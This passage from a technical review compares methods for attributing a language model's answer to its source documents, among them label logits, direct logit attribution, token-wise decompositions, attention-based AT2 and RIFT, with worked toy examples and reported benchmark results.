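Plain Llama 3.1 scored 61.66, 28.81 and 42.06 when it wrote its own citations, better than the untrained logits on every dataset. These results therefore don't show that label logits are a good signal before training.

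Albarede and colleagues also tried training the labels' probabilities instead of their logits. That version scored 62.01, 39.44 and 43.18, well below LoDIT but above the untrained logits. Part of the reason may again be that a loss based on probabilities doesn't fix the scale.

### Changing the number and order of documents

LoDIT did best with five documents, the number it was usually given in training. With six, its overall score fell by 0.6% on ASQA, 5.3% on QAMPARI and 3.3% on ELI5. With four, it fell by 3.1%, 3.2% and 5.3%. Albarede and colleagues tested two to ten documents, and performance dropped further as the number moved away from five. They suggest training on more varied numbers of documents. Ten is the most that LoDIT can handle without more labels.

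A drop with fewer documents may have nothing to do with attribution, since removing a document can remove part of the answer. The drop with six documents is more concerning because the first five are still there, but the overall score doesn't show whether the sixth led to worse answers, refusals or citations.

The test for position bias compared two document orders, the usual one from most to least relevant and its reverse, and two ways of labeling the documents, random and alphabetical. Early in training, the reversed order worked slightly better. By the end, all four combinations had similar overall scores, so any remaining bias has little effect on average performance.

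This is good evidence against a strong preference for the first document or the label AA, but weaker evidence that individual citations are stable. LoDIT could cite AA for one question and BB for another, switch both after a reversal, and still get the same average. Reversing five documents also leaves the third in place, so a preference for the middle position could go unnoticed.

### Nearly the same logits at every word

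Changing the proportion threshold from 75% to 25% lowered the overall score by only 2.4% on ASQA, 3.4% on QAMPARI and 1.6% on ELI5. Albarede and colleagues attribute these small drops to LoDIT giving high logits to the same labels at every token of a sentence. For example, if the label AA has a logit above 3 at all four words of "It opened in 1932", AA passes at any proportion threshold.

They treat this as a sign of confidence, but it also makes LoDIT's scores less useful than they seem for tracing individual words to their sources. LoDIT scores every document at every token, but if AA's logit is as high at "It" and "in" as at "1932", the scores say little more than a single score for the whole sentence would.

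The training encourages this because its targets are the same for every token in a sentence. If a sentence combines facts from two documents, a model that learned the targets perfectly would cite both correctly but could not show which fact came from which document.

LoDIT decides which documents to cite once per sentence, which may be part of the reason its citations do badly on QAMPARI, where a single answer can list many names from different documents. It may attach every document to the whole list, or leave out a document that provided only one name. A model that writes citations as part of its answer can put a marker after each name.

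The threshold test is only indirect evidence of flat logits. The overall score averages three parts, and changing the threshold affects correctness and refusal only when it turns an answer into a refusal or the reverse. If those two scores didn't change on ASQA, the 1.7-point fall in the overall score would mean groundedness fell by 5 points. Among the alternative rules, citing a document based on its highest logit lowered the overall score by 0.7% to 4.7%, and using the average logit lowered it by 2.2% to 4.3%, so the logits can't be completely constant.

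Albarede and colleagues could have settled this by reporting how much each label's logit varies within a sentence. A stricter test would use sentences that combine facts from two documents, with human annotations for each fact, and check whether the right label has the higher logit at the words stating that fact.

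## Splitting an answer token's own logit among the sources

LoDIT uses the logit of a label that the model never writes, but the year in the answer, "1932", also has a logit, which is the sum of many smaller amounts the model computed along the way. Tracing those amounts back to AA, BB and CC requires no labels or training and can give a separate result for each word of the answer. Like LoDIT, this method needs an open-weight model.

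### The logit as a sum

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes, called the token's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever that token appears, and each layer then adds to it twice. First, the layer's attention heads add information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, adds its output. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward networks.

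In "It opened in 1932", the hidden state at "in" determines the logits for the year. Every token t in the vocabulary has an output vector w(t), and its logit is

z(t) = w(t) · r / S

where r is the final hidden state and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. S is a normalization factor that brings hidden states to a standard size. Because r is a sum of components c(1), c(2) and so on, the logit is a sum too:

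z(t) = w(t) · c(1) / S + w(t) · c(2) / S + ...

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. An attention head's term splits further because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If the head gives position j the attention weight α(j) and computes the vector u(j) from that position, position j contributes α(j) × w(t) · u(j) / S. Summing these contributions over all heads and all positions in AA gives AA's direct contribution.

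A toy model has one attention head and hidden states with two entries. Its output vectors are (10, 5) for "1932" and (5, 10) for the closest alternative, "1930".

| | Attention weight | Vector added | Contribution to "1932" | Contribution to "1930" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| BB | 0.2 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| CC | 0.5 | (1, -2) | 0 | -3 |
| Embedding of "in" | | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
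| Feed-forward network | | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | (7, 1) | 15 | 9 |

S is the root mean square of the final hidden state, √((7² + 1²) / 2) = 5. AA's contribution to "1932" is therefore (10 × 3 + 5 × 0) / 5 = 6. The ferry timetable CC gets half the attention but contributes nothing, because the vector it adds is at right angles to the output vector for "1932".

Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so splitting one token's logit doesn't fully settle which sources contributed. The logit of "1932" is 6 higher than that of "1930". AA contributes 3 to that lead, BB contributes 1, and CC contributes 3 by lowering the logit of "1930". Whether the timetable contributed therefore depends on which token "1932" is compared with. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) avoids choosing a rival token by subtracting the average logit over the whole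 vocabulary.

For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 2,500-token prompt, splitting one token's logit across every attention head and position takes roughly a tenth of the arithmetic needed to generate that token.

### What normalization hides

The contributions add up exactly because S is fixed at its value from the actual run. But S depends on the whole hidden state, so removing a component changes it. Without AA's vector, the toy hidden state is (4, 1) and S falls from 5 to about 2.9. "1932" then leads "1930" by about 5.1, because the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller S. Subtracting AA's contribution of 3 from the original lead of 6 would have predicted a lead of only 3.

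Having only two entries exaggerates the effect, but the effect still occurs in real models. If removing a component makes S 2% smaller, a remaining logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which is as large as many components' direct contributions.

### Following each source through every layer

A more serious problem with splitting by position is that direct logit attribution credits the position where information was last stored, which may not be where it came from. By the time a late attention head reads the last word of CC, that word's hidden state may contain information that earlier heads copied from AA. The hidden states of the question and of the words "It opened in" may also contain copied information.

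*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) deals with this by splitting the hidden states from the start. Each position has a separate vector for every input token that could have affected it. At first, a position's hidden state belongs entirely to its own token. Attention then mixes these vectors using the attention weights from the actual run, and normalization divides them all by the scale from that run. The model's built-in constants go into a separate leftover term. The logit is then the sum of one amount per input token plus the leftover term.

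Feed-forward networks are the hard part because they aren't linear. A typical neuron in an older network adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it's positive and zero otherwise. Oh and Schuler replace this function (or a smooth one) with its tangent at the value the neuron received. The result matches the model's output exactly, but only for that run.

Suppose a neuron receives 2 from AA, 2 from BB and -1 from the question, so its input and output are both 3. The tangent rule assigns 2 each to AA and BB and -1 to the question. Removing AA alone lowers the output by 2, as predicted. But removing both documents leaves an input of -1 and an output of 0, so the output falls by 3 instead of the predicted 4.

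To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution from every logit in the vocabulary, apply softmax again, and record how far the log-probability of the next word falls. They call this ablating the token's contribution, but they never run the model without the token. In a 125-million-parameter model, they found that the measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. This shows that it differs from those measures, but not that it better predicts the effect of removing a token.

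Their other results suggest that such a measure tends to pick out words that often occur with the predicted word, as when "wedding" precedes "groom", and earlier copies of the predicted word. The co-occurring words contributed most, but the copies also contributed a lot, so the year in AA would probably get a high score for "1932".

#### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar decomposition but divides each neuron's output differently. It applies softmax to the amounts that the sources feed into the neuron and gives each source the resulting fraction of the output. In the example above, AA and BB would get 1.46 each and the question 0.07. These shares add up to 3, as the tangent rule's do. Many different divisions add up exactly, so an exact sum guarantees only that the method has distributed the whole logit.

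Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic and support it with experiments. They used short factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", deleted the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and reran Llama 2 7B. The probability of the correct answer fell by 80.8% with the softmax rule and 59.4% with a linear one. In a larger comparison on Llama 2 13B, deleting DePass's top tokens did more damage than deleting those chosen by gradients or attention. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

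Another of their tests comes closer to source attribution. They gave models a false statement as background information, which cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of questions from 60.6% to 3.3%. They then trained a simple classifier to detect untruthfulness in the hidden states, used DePass to find the input tokens behind that signal, and deleted them. Accuracy recovered to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% when they deleted the tokens the classifier itself flagged. This older approach did better on another set of questions with two Qwen2 models. The test traces a classifier's score instead of an answer's logit, but it shows that a decomposition can identify input text that changes the answer.

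One of their examples again shows that comparing the answer token with an alternative can change which source ranks first. After "The capital of France is", the word "capital" contributes 8.94 to the logit of "Paris" and "France" contributes 5.06. For the alternative continuation "known", the contributions are 6.00 and 1.80. So "France" accounts for more of the lead of "Paris" over "known" (3.26) than "capital" does (2.94).

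DePass takes a single forward pass, but one that needs much more memory and computation than usual. Splitting a 2,500-token prompt by token would produce about 26 billion numbers per layer, or 51 gigabytes at two bytes each. Splitting by document is more practical. With five documents and one part for everything else, most steps run six times, so the arithmetic is roughly that of six forward passes. Leave-one-out on five documents takes five forward passes, each over a shorter prompt. Hong and colleagues report that DePass took 7 seconds where ablation took 321, but that was for scoring the 11,008 neurons in one layer, and there is no such saving with only a few sources.

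#### Why attention went where it did

DePass and the method of Oh and Schuler both take the attention weights as given. If the word "opened" in the question made a head attend to the year in AA, the year gets credit for what the head copied, but "opened" gets none for directing the head there. Hong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, try to close the gap with UNPACK, a method that starts at the answer token's logit and works backwards through the model. At each attention head, it gives a third of the credit to whatever supplied the copied content, a third to whatever made that position a good match, and a third to whatever determined what the head was matching against. The equal split is a convention, and the total credit is only approximately preserved because of a safeguard against extreme values.

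They tested it on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the best version gave "Alice" the most credit in 97% of 100 prompts. Versions that followed only the matching positions did so in at most 21%. When they traced what raised the logit of "Bob" instead, the first "Bob" got 22.2% of the credit and the second got 7.3%. This fits earlier findings that the second mention triggers a mechanism that suppresses the repeated name. So two copies of the same word can play very different roles, which is encouraging for cases like AA and BB.

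Chen and colleagues also checked part of the method by ablation. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they cut selected components off from later layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within each layer, the average rank correlation between the method's scores and the decline in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.96. But these scores describe how strongly components affect one another across many texts, not how much one document affected one answer. None of the three studies compares a document's contribution with its leave-one-out score.

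### Logit-Contribution Scoring and gradients

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses direct contributions to the answer token's logit to find the attention heads that retrieve information from long documents. For each head, it compares the contribution from the relevant passage with that from an equal length of other text. In the paper's illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

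Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling heads chosen by attention alone, using the same comparison between passages, reduced it to 0.148. Choosing heads by attention worked better in one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B.

This is strong evidence that the heads matter as a group, but the scores were much less reliable for individual heads. Gema and colleagues also measured heads' effects by swapping internal values between runs. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by direct contribution.

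Logit-Contribution Scoring adds little computation, since one forward pass supplies all the values. Gradients take more computation but also cover indirect routes through the model. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of the answer token's logit with respect to each input token and uses the gradient's length as the score. This requires one backward pass per answer token. At the speeds estimated earlier, a 2,500-token prompt would take about 2 seconds per answer token, including the forward pass.

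They tested this word-specific gradient and two variants by blanking out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in models with up to 4 billion parameters. The variants don't use the chosen word. One measures the sensitivity of the whole probability distribution, and the other that of the model's confidence. Both matched or beat the word-specific gradient at finding tokens whose removal made the correct word less likely. The gradient of a word's own logit was therefore not the best guide even to that word's probability, perhaps because a logit can change without changing the gap between it and the other logits.

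### Direct and total effects

A component's total effect is the change in the output after altering the component and rerunning the rest of the model. This can differ greatly from its direct contribution. For example, a head that copies "1932" from AA into the hidden state at the end of the question may contribute nothing directly to the year's logit, because it writes to a different position. The head is still essential if a later head reads the year from there.

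Disabling a component can also lower a token's logit by less than the component's direct contribution, because later layers may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Late feed-forward networks also tended to lower the logit of the most likely token. Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair by disabling single attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, reran the later layers, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution.

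For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes disabling a head raised the logit. For some heads with large direct contributions, the contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of disabling the head.

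The normalization factor explains part of self-repair, possibly about 30%. Rushing and Nanda disabled one head in a smaller model and looked at the 2% of tokens where that head had contributed most. The factor shrank for about 91% of those tokens, which enlarged the remaining logits. Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and have nothing to cancel once the head is disabled. In that case, the net gain was always less than the original 0.5, because negative contributions elsewhere in the sum offset some of it.

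*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the amount of apparent repair can depend on the choice of ablation, because replacing a component's output with zero, with its average or with its output on another text changes it by different amounts. It also points out that direct logit attribution becomes less accurate for layers further from the output, which would explain why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

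Self-repair after disabling a head may be an artifact of the test, because normal use may never put the model in that state. Deleting document AA only shortens the prompt, so if the model then uses BB, that isn't an artifact. Direct contributions and leave-one-out scores can therefore differ widely without either being wrong. In the toy example, AA and BB contribute 6 and 5 to the logit of "1932", but both could still have the leave-one-out score of 0.1 from the earlier table.

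### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes "The history says the bridge opened in 1932, and the newspaper agrees" and then gives the year. When it produces the final "1932", its attention heads can copy the year from its own reasoning a few words earlier. The documents' direct contributions to that token's logit may be tiny, even though the reasoning depended on them completely.

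Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this with Qwen-3 8B on questions that required finding several facts in a long text. They traced the final answer back with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the layers, and calculated the share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% by credit. That share was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first, although its answers were correct in both cases. As the reasoning got longer, the fraction of credit assigned to it rose from about 80% to over 90%.

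The ranking of the input tokens among themselves got worse. Reasoning tokens could not have pushed them off the list, because Pan and colleagues left the model's own words out of the ranking. A plausible reason is that most of the credit goes to the reasoning, and the small amounts left for the input are a poor measure of which parts of it mattered.

#### Adding up a span

The obvious remedy is to trace the answer to the reasoning, and then each word of the reasoning to the input. This is slow with most tracing methods, because they handle one word at a time and the reasoning may run to thousands of words. FlashTrace, a method from Pan and colleagues, handles a whole span at once.

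It relies on the fact that the vector u(j), which an attention head computes from position j, is the same whichever later position is reading it. If three words of the answer give "1932" in AA attention weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the total that AA's "1932" adds to them is

0.3 × u + 0.1 × u + 0.2 × u = 0.6 × u

FlashTrace adds the weights first and then multiplies once, so its computation grows with the context length rather than with the context length times the span length.

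FlashTrace's scores, however, measure how much of the hidden state came from each source, whether or not that contribution raised the logit of the word the model wrote, so they aren't shares of a logit. FlashTrace measures a vector's size by adding the absolute values of its entries. It scores each contribution by how much smaller the span's combined vector would be without it, counting negative results as zero. In the toy example, AA and BB would score 3 each and CC would score 0. Pan and colleagues state that the score isn't a direct causal effect and use separate tests to check how well it predicts one.

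#### Passing credit back through the reasoning

FlashTrace first traces the answer to everything before it. It then traces the reasoning to the input, weighting each word of the reasoning by the credit it received in the first step.

Suppose the first step assigns 0.06 to AA, 0.04 to BB and 0.90 to the reasoning. The second step traces the reasoning and assigns 0.30 to AA, 0.10 to BB and 0.60 to earlier parts of the reasoning. AA's final score is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33, and BB's is 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13. The remaining 0.54 is assigned to the reasoning, and a further step would move some of it to the sources. Pan and colleagues found that one extra step was usually enough.

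FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain 5,000 generated tokens. The fastest alternative, which traces one token at a time, took over 38 minutes, and Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times. Combining words into spans reduces accuracy somewhat. On one set of questions, tracing every word separately took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and scored about 10% better in a test that masks the top-ranked input tokens.

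The 130-fold figure is relative only to other tracing methods. By the earlier estimates, ContextCite's 32 passes over a 2,500-token prompt and a 5,000-token response would take about 32 seconds on one chip, close to FlashTrace's time. But ablation can miss a source's influence if the system keeps the reasoning fixed and scores only the final answer, as in the earlier example of the birth year and the age. Scoring the reasoning together with the answer avoids this.

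#### How well it works

Pan and colleagues masked the input tokens step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the probability of the full response fell. The score runs roughly from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, FlashTrace scored 0.033 and the best alternative scored 0.074. On mathematics problems, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.348 and 0.354.

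FlashTrace's advantage in finding the relevant input tokens is less certain. Pan and colleagues report that, in a test that follows variables through a series of assignments, FlashTrace found 70% of the relevant tokens and AttnLRP found 21%. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated both methods on the same examples and got 72% for FlashTrace and 83% for AttnLRP. They counted only tokens in the body of the passage, which may explain why their results differ. If so, AttnLRP ranked tokens within the passage quite well in the first test, but gave much of its credit to instructions and other text outside it.

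Liang and colleagues' own method, DeltaTrace, addresses the problem of neurons that don't respond linearly. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the sources masked, keeping the response fixed. It then uses the slope of the line between the two runs instead of the tangent at one point. In the earlier neuron example, masking AA and BB lowers the input from 3 to -1 and the output from 3 to 0, so the slope is 0.75. Each document contributed 2 to the input, so each gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and together they account for the output's fall of 3.

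DeltaTrace applies rules of this kind throughout the model, so its scores add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. Sources that made the response less likely can get negative scores. On Qwen3-8B, it had the best score in the masking test on 10 of 13 tasks, and improved the result for mathematics from 0.349 to 0.232. It took about as long as FlashTrace with one extra step (11.4 seconds against 12.2). But it needs a second forward pass without the sources and then a backward pass, so it no longer relies only on the run that produced the answer. It also measures only the effect of masking all the sources together, so the division between AA and BB still comes from its rules. Finding out what the model would write without AA alone would take another run.

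## Predicting the effect of removal from attention weights

Attention weights, like the label logits, are by-products of generation. When Llama 3.1 8B writes a token, each of its 1,024 attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can read. AA's share for a head is the sum of that head's weights on AA's words. A large share doesn't prove that AA mattered. In the toy model, the ferry timetable got half the attention but contributed nothing to the logit of "1932".

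The simplest score averages a source's share of the attention over all heads. In the ContextCite experiments, this average did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model and badly on another. An example in Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's 2025 paper on AT2 suggests why. Phi-3.5-mini listed a football kicker's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the match report, but heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to words that seem unrelated to the answer. The average includes all of these heads, and its top-scoring token seemed arbitrary.

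### One coefficient for each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) keeps the heads separate and learns how much to rely on each one. The score of source s is

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × a(h, s)

where a(h, s) is the weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, added up over the source and averaged over the tokens of the statement. The coefficient θ(h) belongs to the head and stays the same for every prompt. Here is an example with two heads, whose coefficients are 2.0 and 0.1:

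| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| BB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| CC | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The plain average puts the ferry timetable first, and AT2 puts it last.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from ablations. For each training answer, they made 32 random removals, as in ContextCite, and recorded the statement's log-odds each time. They removed a source by blocking all attention to it, which leaves the other tokens' positions unchanged. They chose the coefficients that made the total score of the remaining sources correlate most closely with the log-odds. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 doesn't have to repeat the ablations for each new answer.

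AT2 therefore divides credit much as ContextCite does. Its training favors high scores for both AA and BB, even though each has a leave-one-out score of 0.1.

The correlation also ignores scale. If removing documents changes one answer's log-odds by up to 5 and another's by up to 0.01, the same AT2 scores could correlate perfectly with the changes in both. AT2 learns to rank the sources of one answer, not to detect whether the documents mattered at all. A system that needs to detect this could run one more forward pass without the documents.

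Training AT2 used 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. At the earlier estimate of 0.4 seconds for a 2,500-token prompt, this would take about seven hours on one chip. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per answer, so after roughly 2,000 answers AT2 has saved as many passes as its training used. Each new model needs its own coefficients.

### How accurate and how fast

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions. They removed the five top-ranked sources and also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient score throughout. It did about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly.

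Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, which is useful because developers rarely know in advance what users will ask. In a test on HotpotQA, the researchers kept only the top-ranked passages and asked the question again. Answers improved more when AT2 chose the passages than when ContextCite chose them using 32 removals.

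On an A100, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. By the earlier estimate, that is under 0.2 seconds for a 2,500-token prompt. These times include recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store them. A system that can access the weights during generation only needs to keep a running total for each head and source, which is 5,120 numbers for five documents.

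*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to find the parts of an image that influenced a model's reasoning. A background process scores the image regions for one step of the reasoning while the model writes the next. Training took about 4.5 hours on one chip. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, scoring took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through the layers.

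The two methods predicted the effects of removal about equally well, scoring 0.72 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Average attention scored 0.40, only slightly better than random scores at 0.31. Random scores can do this well if they are all positive, because their sum still rises as more of the image remains. Kang and colleagues trained only on answers that the model got right, so their coefficients may be less reliable for wrong answers, which people often have most reason to trace.

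### RIFT: following the strongest path

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) avoids training by treating the model as an electrical network. Each token has a node at every layer, and wires lead from each node to the same token and to later tokens in the next layer. A wire's conductance is half the attention weight between its two tokens, averaged over the heads. The wire from a token to itself gets an extra 0.5, because the hidden state carries over from layer to layer. A wire's resistance is 1 divided by its conductance, and a path's resistance is the sum of its wires' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any path from it to the position where the model writes the answer.

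Suppose a model has three layers. The attention weights from the answer position to "1932" in AA are 0.02, 0.25 and 0.05, and the weight to a word in CC is 0.12 in every layer. Moving to the answer position adds a resistance of 2 divided by the weight, while staying in place adds at most 2. If we take 2 for staying and consider only paths that move once, AA's best path has a resistance of 2 + 8 + 2 = 12, and CC's has 2 + 16.7 + 2 = 20.7. AA therefore has the higher RIFT score, 0.083 against 0.048, even though CC's weights have the higher sum, 0.36 against 0.32.

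Older methods add up all the paths from a token to the answer position, which favors early tokens because they have more paths. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 paths to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. One such method, attention flow, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, regardless of what the tokens were.

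To test RIFT, Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens with others of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Over nine sets of prompts and four models, the average rank correlation between RIFT's scores and these effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The effects were noisy, since those of two different replacements for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as a second replacement did. Scoring a whole prompt took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread.

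Some of that correlation comes from the easy distinction between words in the relevant records and all other words. On the artificial lookup tasks, that distinction alone would have given correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT did better on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts and beat a score that marked only the answer word and the words from the question.

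Jin and colleagues tested RIFT only on prompts of up to 307 tokens, one-token answers, and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its computation grows with the square of the prompt length, so a 2,500-token prompt would take roughly 0.2 seconds, and it needs attention weights from every layer. Their main measure counted only the size of an effect, and the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.47 when they included its direction. They didn't compare RIFT with AT2 or test the removal of whole documents, so its value for attributing a long answer to its sources is unknown.

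### Learning from removals or from citations

AT2's coefficients predict the effect of removing text. The same attention weights can instead predict which text supports a statement if the heads are chosen using relevance or citation labels.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compared both kinds of training on six Llama and Qwen models. Alongside AT2, it tested equal weighting of all heads and QR, which averages the 16 or 32 heads that gave the highest scores to relevant documents in training questions. The test counted how many of the supporting documents each method ranked near the top. QR and AT2 beat equal weighting in almost every case, so learning from removals also helped to find support. The study did not test whether QR's heads predict the effects of removal.

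Attention worked less well when an answer depended on a chain of facts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another gives the date of a coup in Kinshasa. All the attention methods were better at finding documents like the second, which contains the answer. AT2 counts only attention directly from the answer to a source, so it can miss a fact that the model combined with others at an earlier position. Attention methods also did worse on Qwen models than on Llama models. They improved when Buchmann and Gurevych excluded the model's written reasoning from the calculation.

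*Reading Citations from Attention* uses the single head whose attention most often falls on the source sentence closest in meaning to the part of the answer being written. This head gave citation scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tasks where GPT-4o judges whether citations support the answer. Before scoring, the method rescales the head's attention so that the documents' shares add up to 1, which can hide that the documents received little of the attention in total.

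The method can leave a statement uncited if attention is spread too evenly across the sources. It takes the largest share of attention, subtracts a measure of spread between 0 and 1, and cites a source only if the result is above -0.7. With three sources, the largest share is at least 0.33, so the result can't fall below -0.67 and the method would always cite something. The rule makes sense only for longer lists of sources.

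*Attr-Kit* (Sundaresan, Gupta and Mahapatra, 2026) also targets support and introduces a signal called Value Flow. Like the attention methods, Value Flow comes from the model's internal activations and requires no extra writing. On average, it was 1.4 times as accurate as citations written by the same model. Sundaresan and colleagues also estimated that the best possible selection from any of the internal signals they examined would give nearly perfect attributions. This is an upper limit, and a method still has to find that selection without knowing the answers.

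Tests against source labels can favor methods that don't depend on the model's behavior. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces information through conversations with AI agents. In one set of conversations, ContextCite found 41.6% of the original sources, the attention-based AttnTrace found 56.0%, and a search for text with a similar meaning found 59.3%, although such a search can't show what influenced the model.

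Training on removals has the opposite weakness. As Trinh and colleagues point out, a passage can score low because the model already knows its content, even if a reader would want it cited. Support labels would credit that passage, but not one that the model misread.

### Identifier logits trained on removals

No published method appears to train identifier logits to predict the effects of ablation. The closest is Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who used ablation to train a model that writes its citations as sentence numbers. For a statement R, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

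reward(E) = log p(R | only E) - log p(R | C without E)

With the earlier figures for the bridge, citing only AA gives a reward of -0.3 - (-0.3) = 0, because BB can replace it. Citing both AA and BB gives -0.2 - (-3.2) = 3.0. Adding the ferry timetable also gives 3.0, so the reward alone doesn't discourage unnecessary citations. Chuang and colleagues limited the length of candidate citations and added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that the model couldn't improve just by citing more. Without this balancing, the citation score on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

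They started with a model that already wrote citations, sampled up to ten alternative citations for each statement, and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward. Its average score on LongBench-Cite rose from 73.8 to 77.9. In another experiment, they first taught a model to cite using labels from ContextCite instead of labels from commercial AI models, and it scored 65.7. The lower score doesn't show that its citations less accurately identified the text that influenced its answers, because it had fewer training examples and the benchmark measured whether the cited text supported each statement.

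An identifier-logit version could keep LoDIT's labels but train each label's logit to match the measured effect of removing its document, instead of a target from annotated citations. The effects would be measured by removing documents and recording how the probability of each token in the training answer changes. AA's target would be high at "1932" and close to zero at "in", and BB would get credit even if an annotator had cited only AA. By the earlier estimates, running all 32 combinations of five documents for each of LoDIT's 20,312 training examples would take about 11 hours on one chip.

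Training could also change how the model uses its documents, which would outdate the measured effects. Researchers could remeasure the effects during training, or leave the model unchanged and fit a small formula to its existing label logits, as AT2 does with attention weights. The second option would take little compute and would test whether untrained label logits contain any information about the effects of removal.

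Sampling causes a further difficulty, because the model computes the label logits before the system picks the next token. If the system picked "1930" instead of "1932", the label logits at that step would be the same, even though removing AA would probably make "1932" less likely and "1930" more likely. The attention weights at that step would also be the same, so AT2 has this difficulty too.

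## Why a high logit need not mean that a document was used

For Albarede and colleagues, a good attribution method should give "direct evidence about the causal relationship" between an answer and each document. They argue that label logits do this, in roughly four steps:

1. The label's logit comes from the model that writes the answer, not from a separate judge.
2. The model computes it at the same moment as the answer word.
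3. The logit depends on the documents in the prompt.
4. So a high logit for AA shows that AA contributed to the word.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. They show that AA affected its own label's logit, but readers care whether AA affected the word "1932".

### Two results from one hidden state

The model computes the logits for "1932" and "AA" by multiplying the same hidden state, the one at the word "in", by two different output vectors. It doesn't use either logit to compute the other. They interact only in the softmax, where the label's share of the probability is negligible. Removing "AA" from the vocabulary just before that step wouldn't stop the model from writing "1932". The label's logit is therefore not a step in producing the year, though it could still indicate what produced it.

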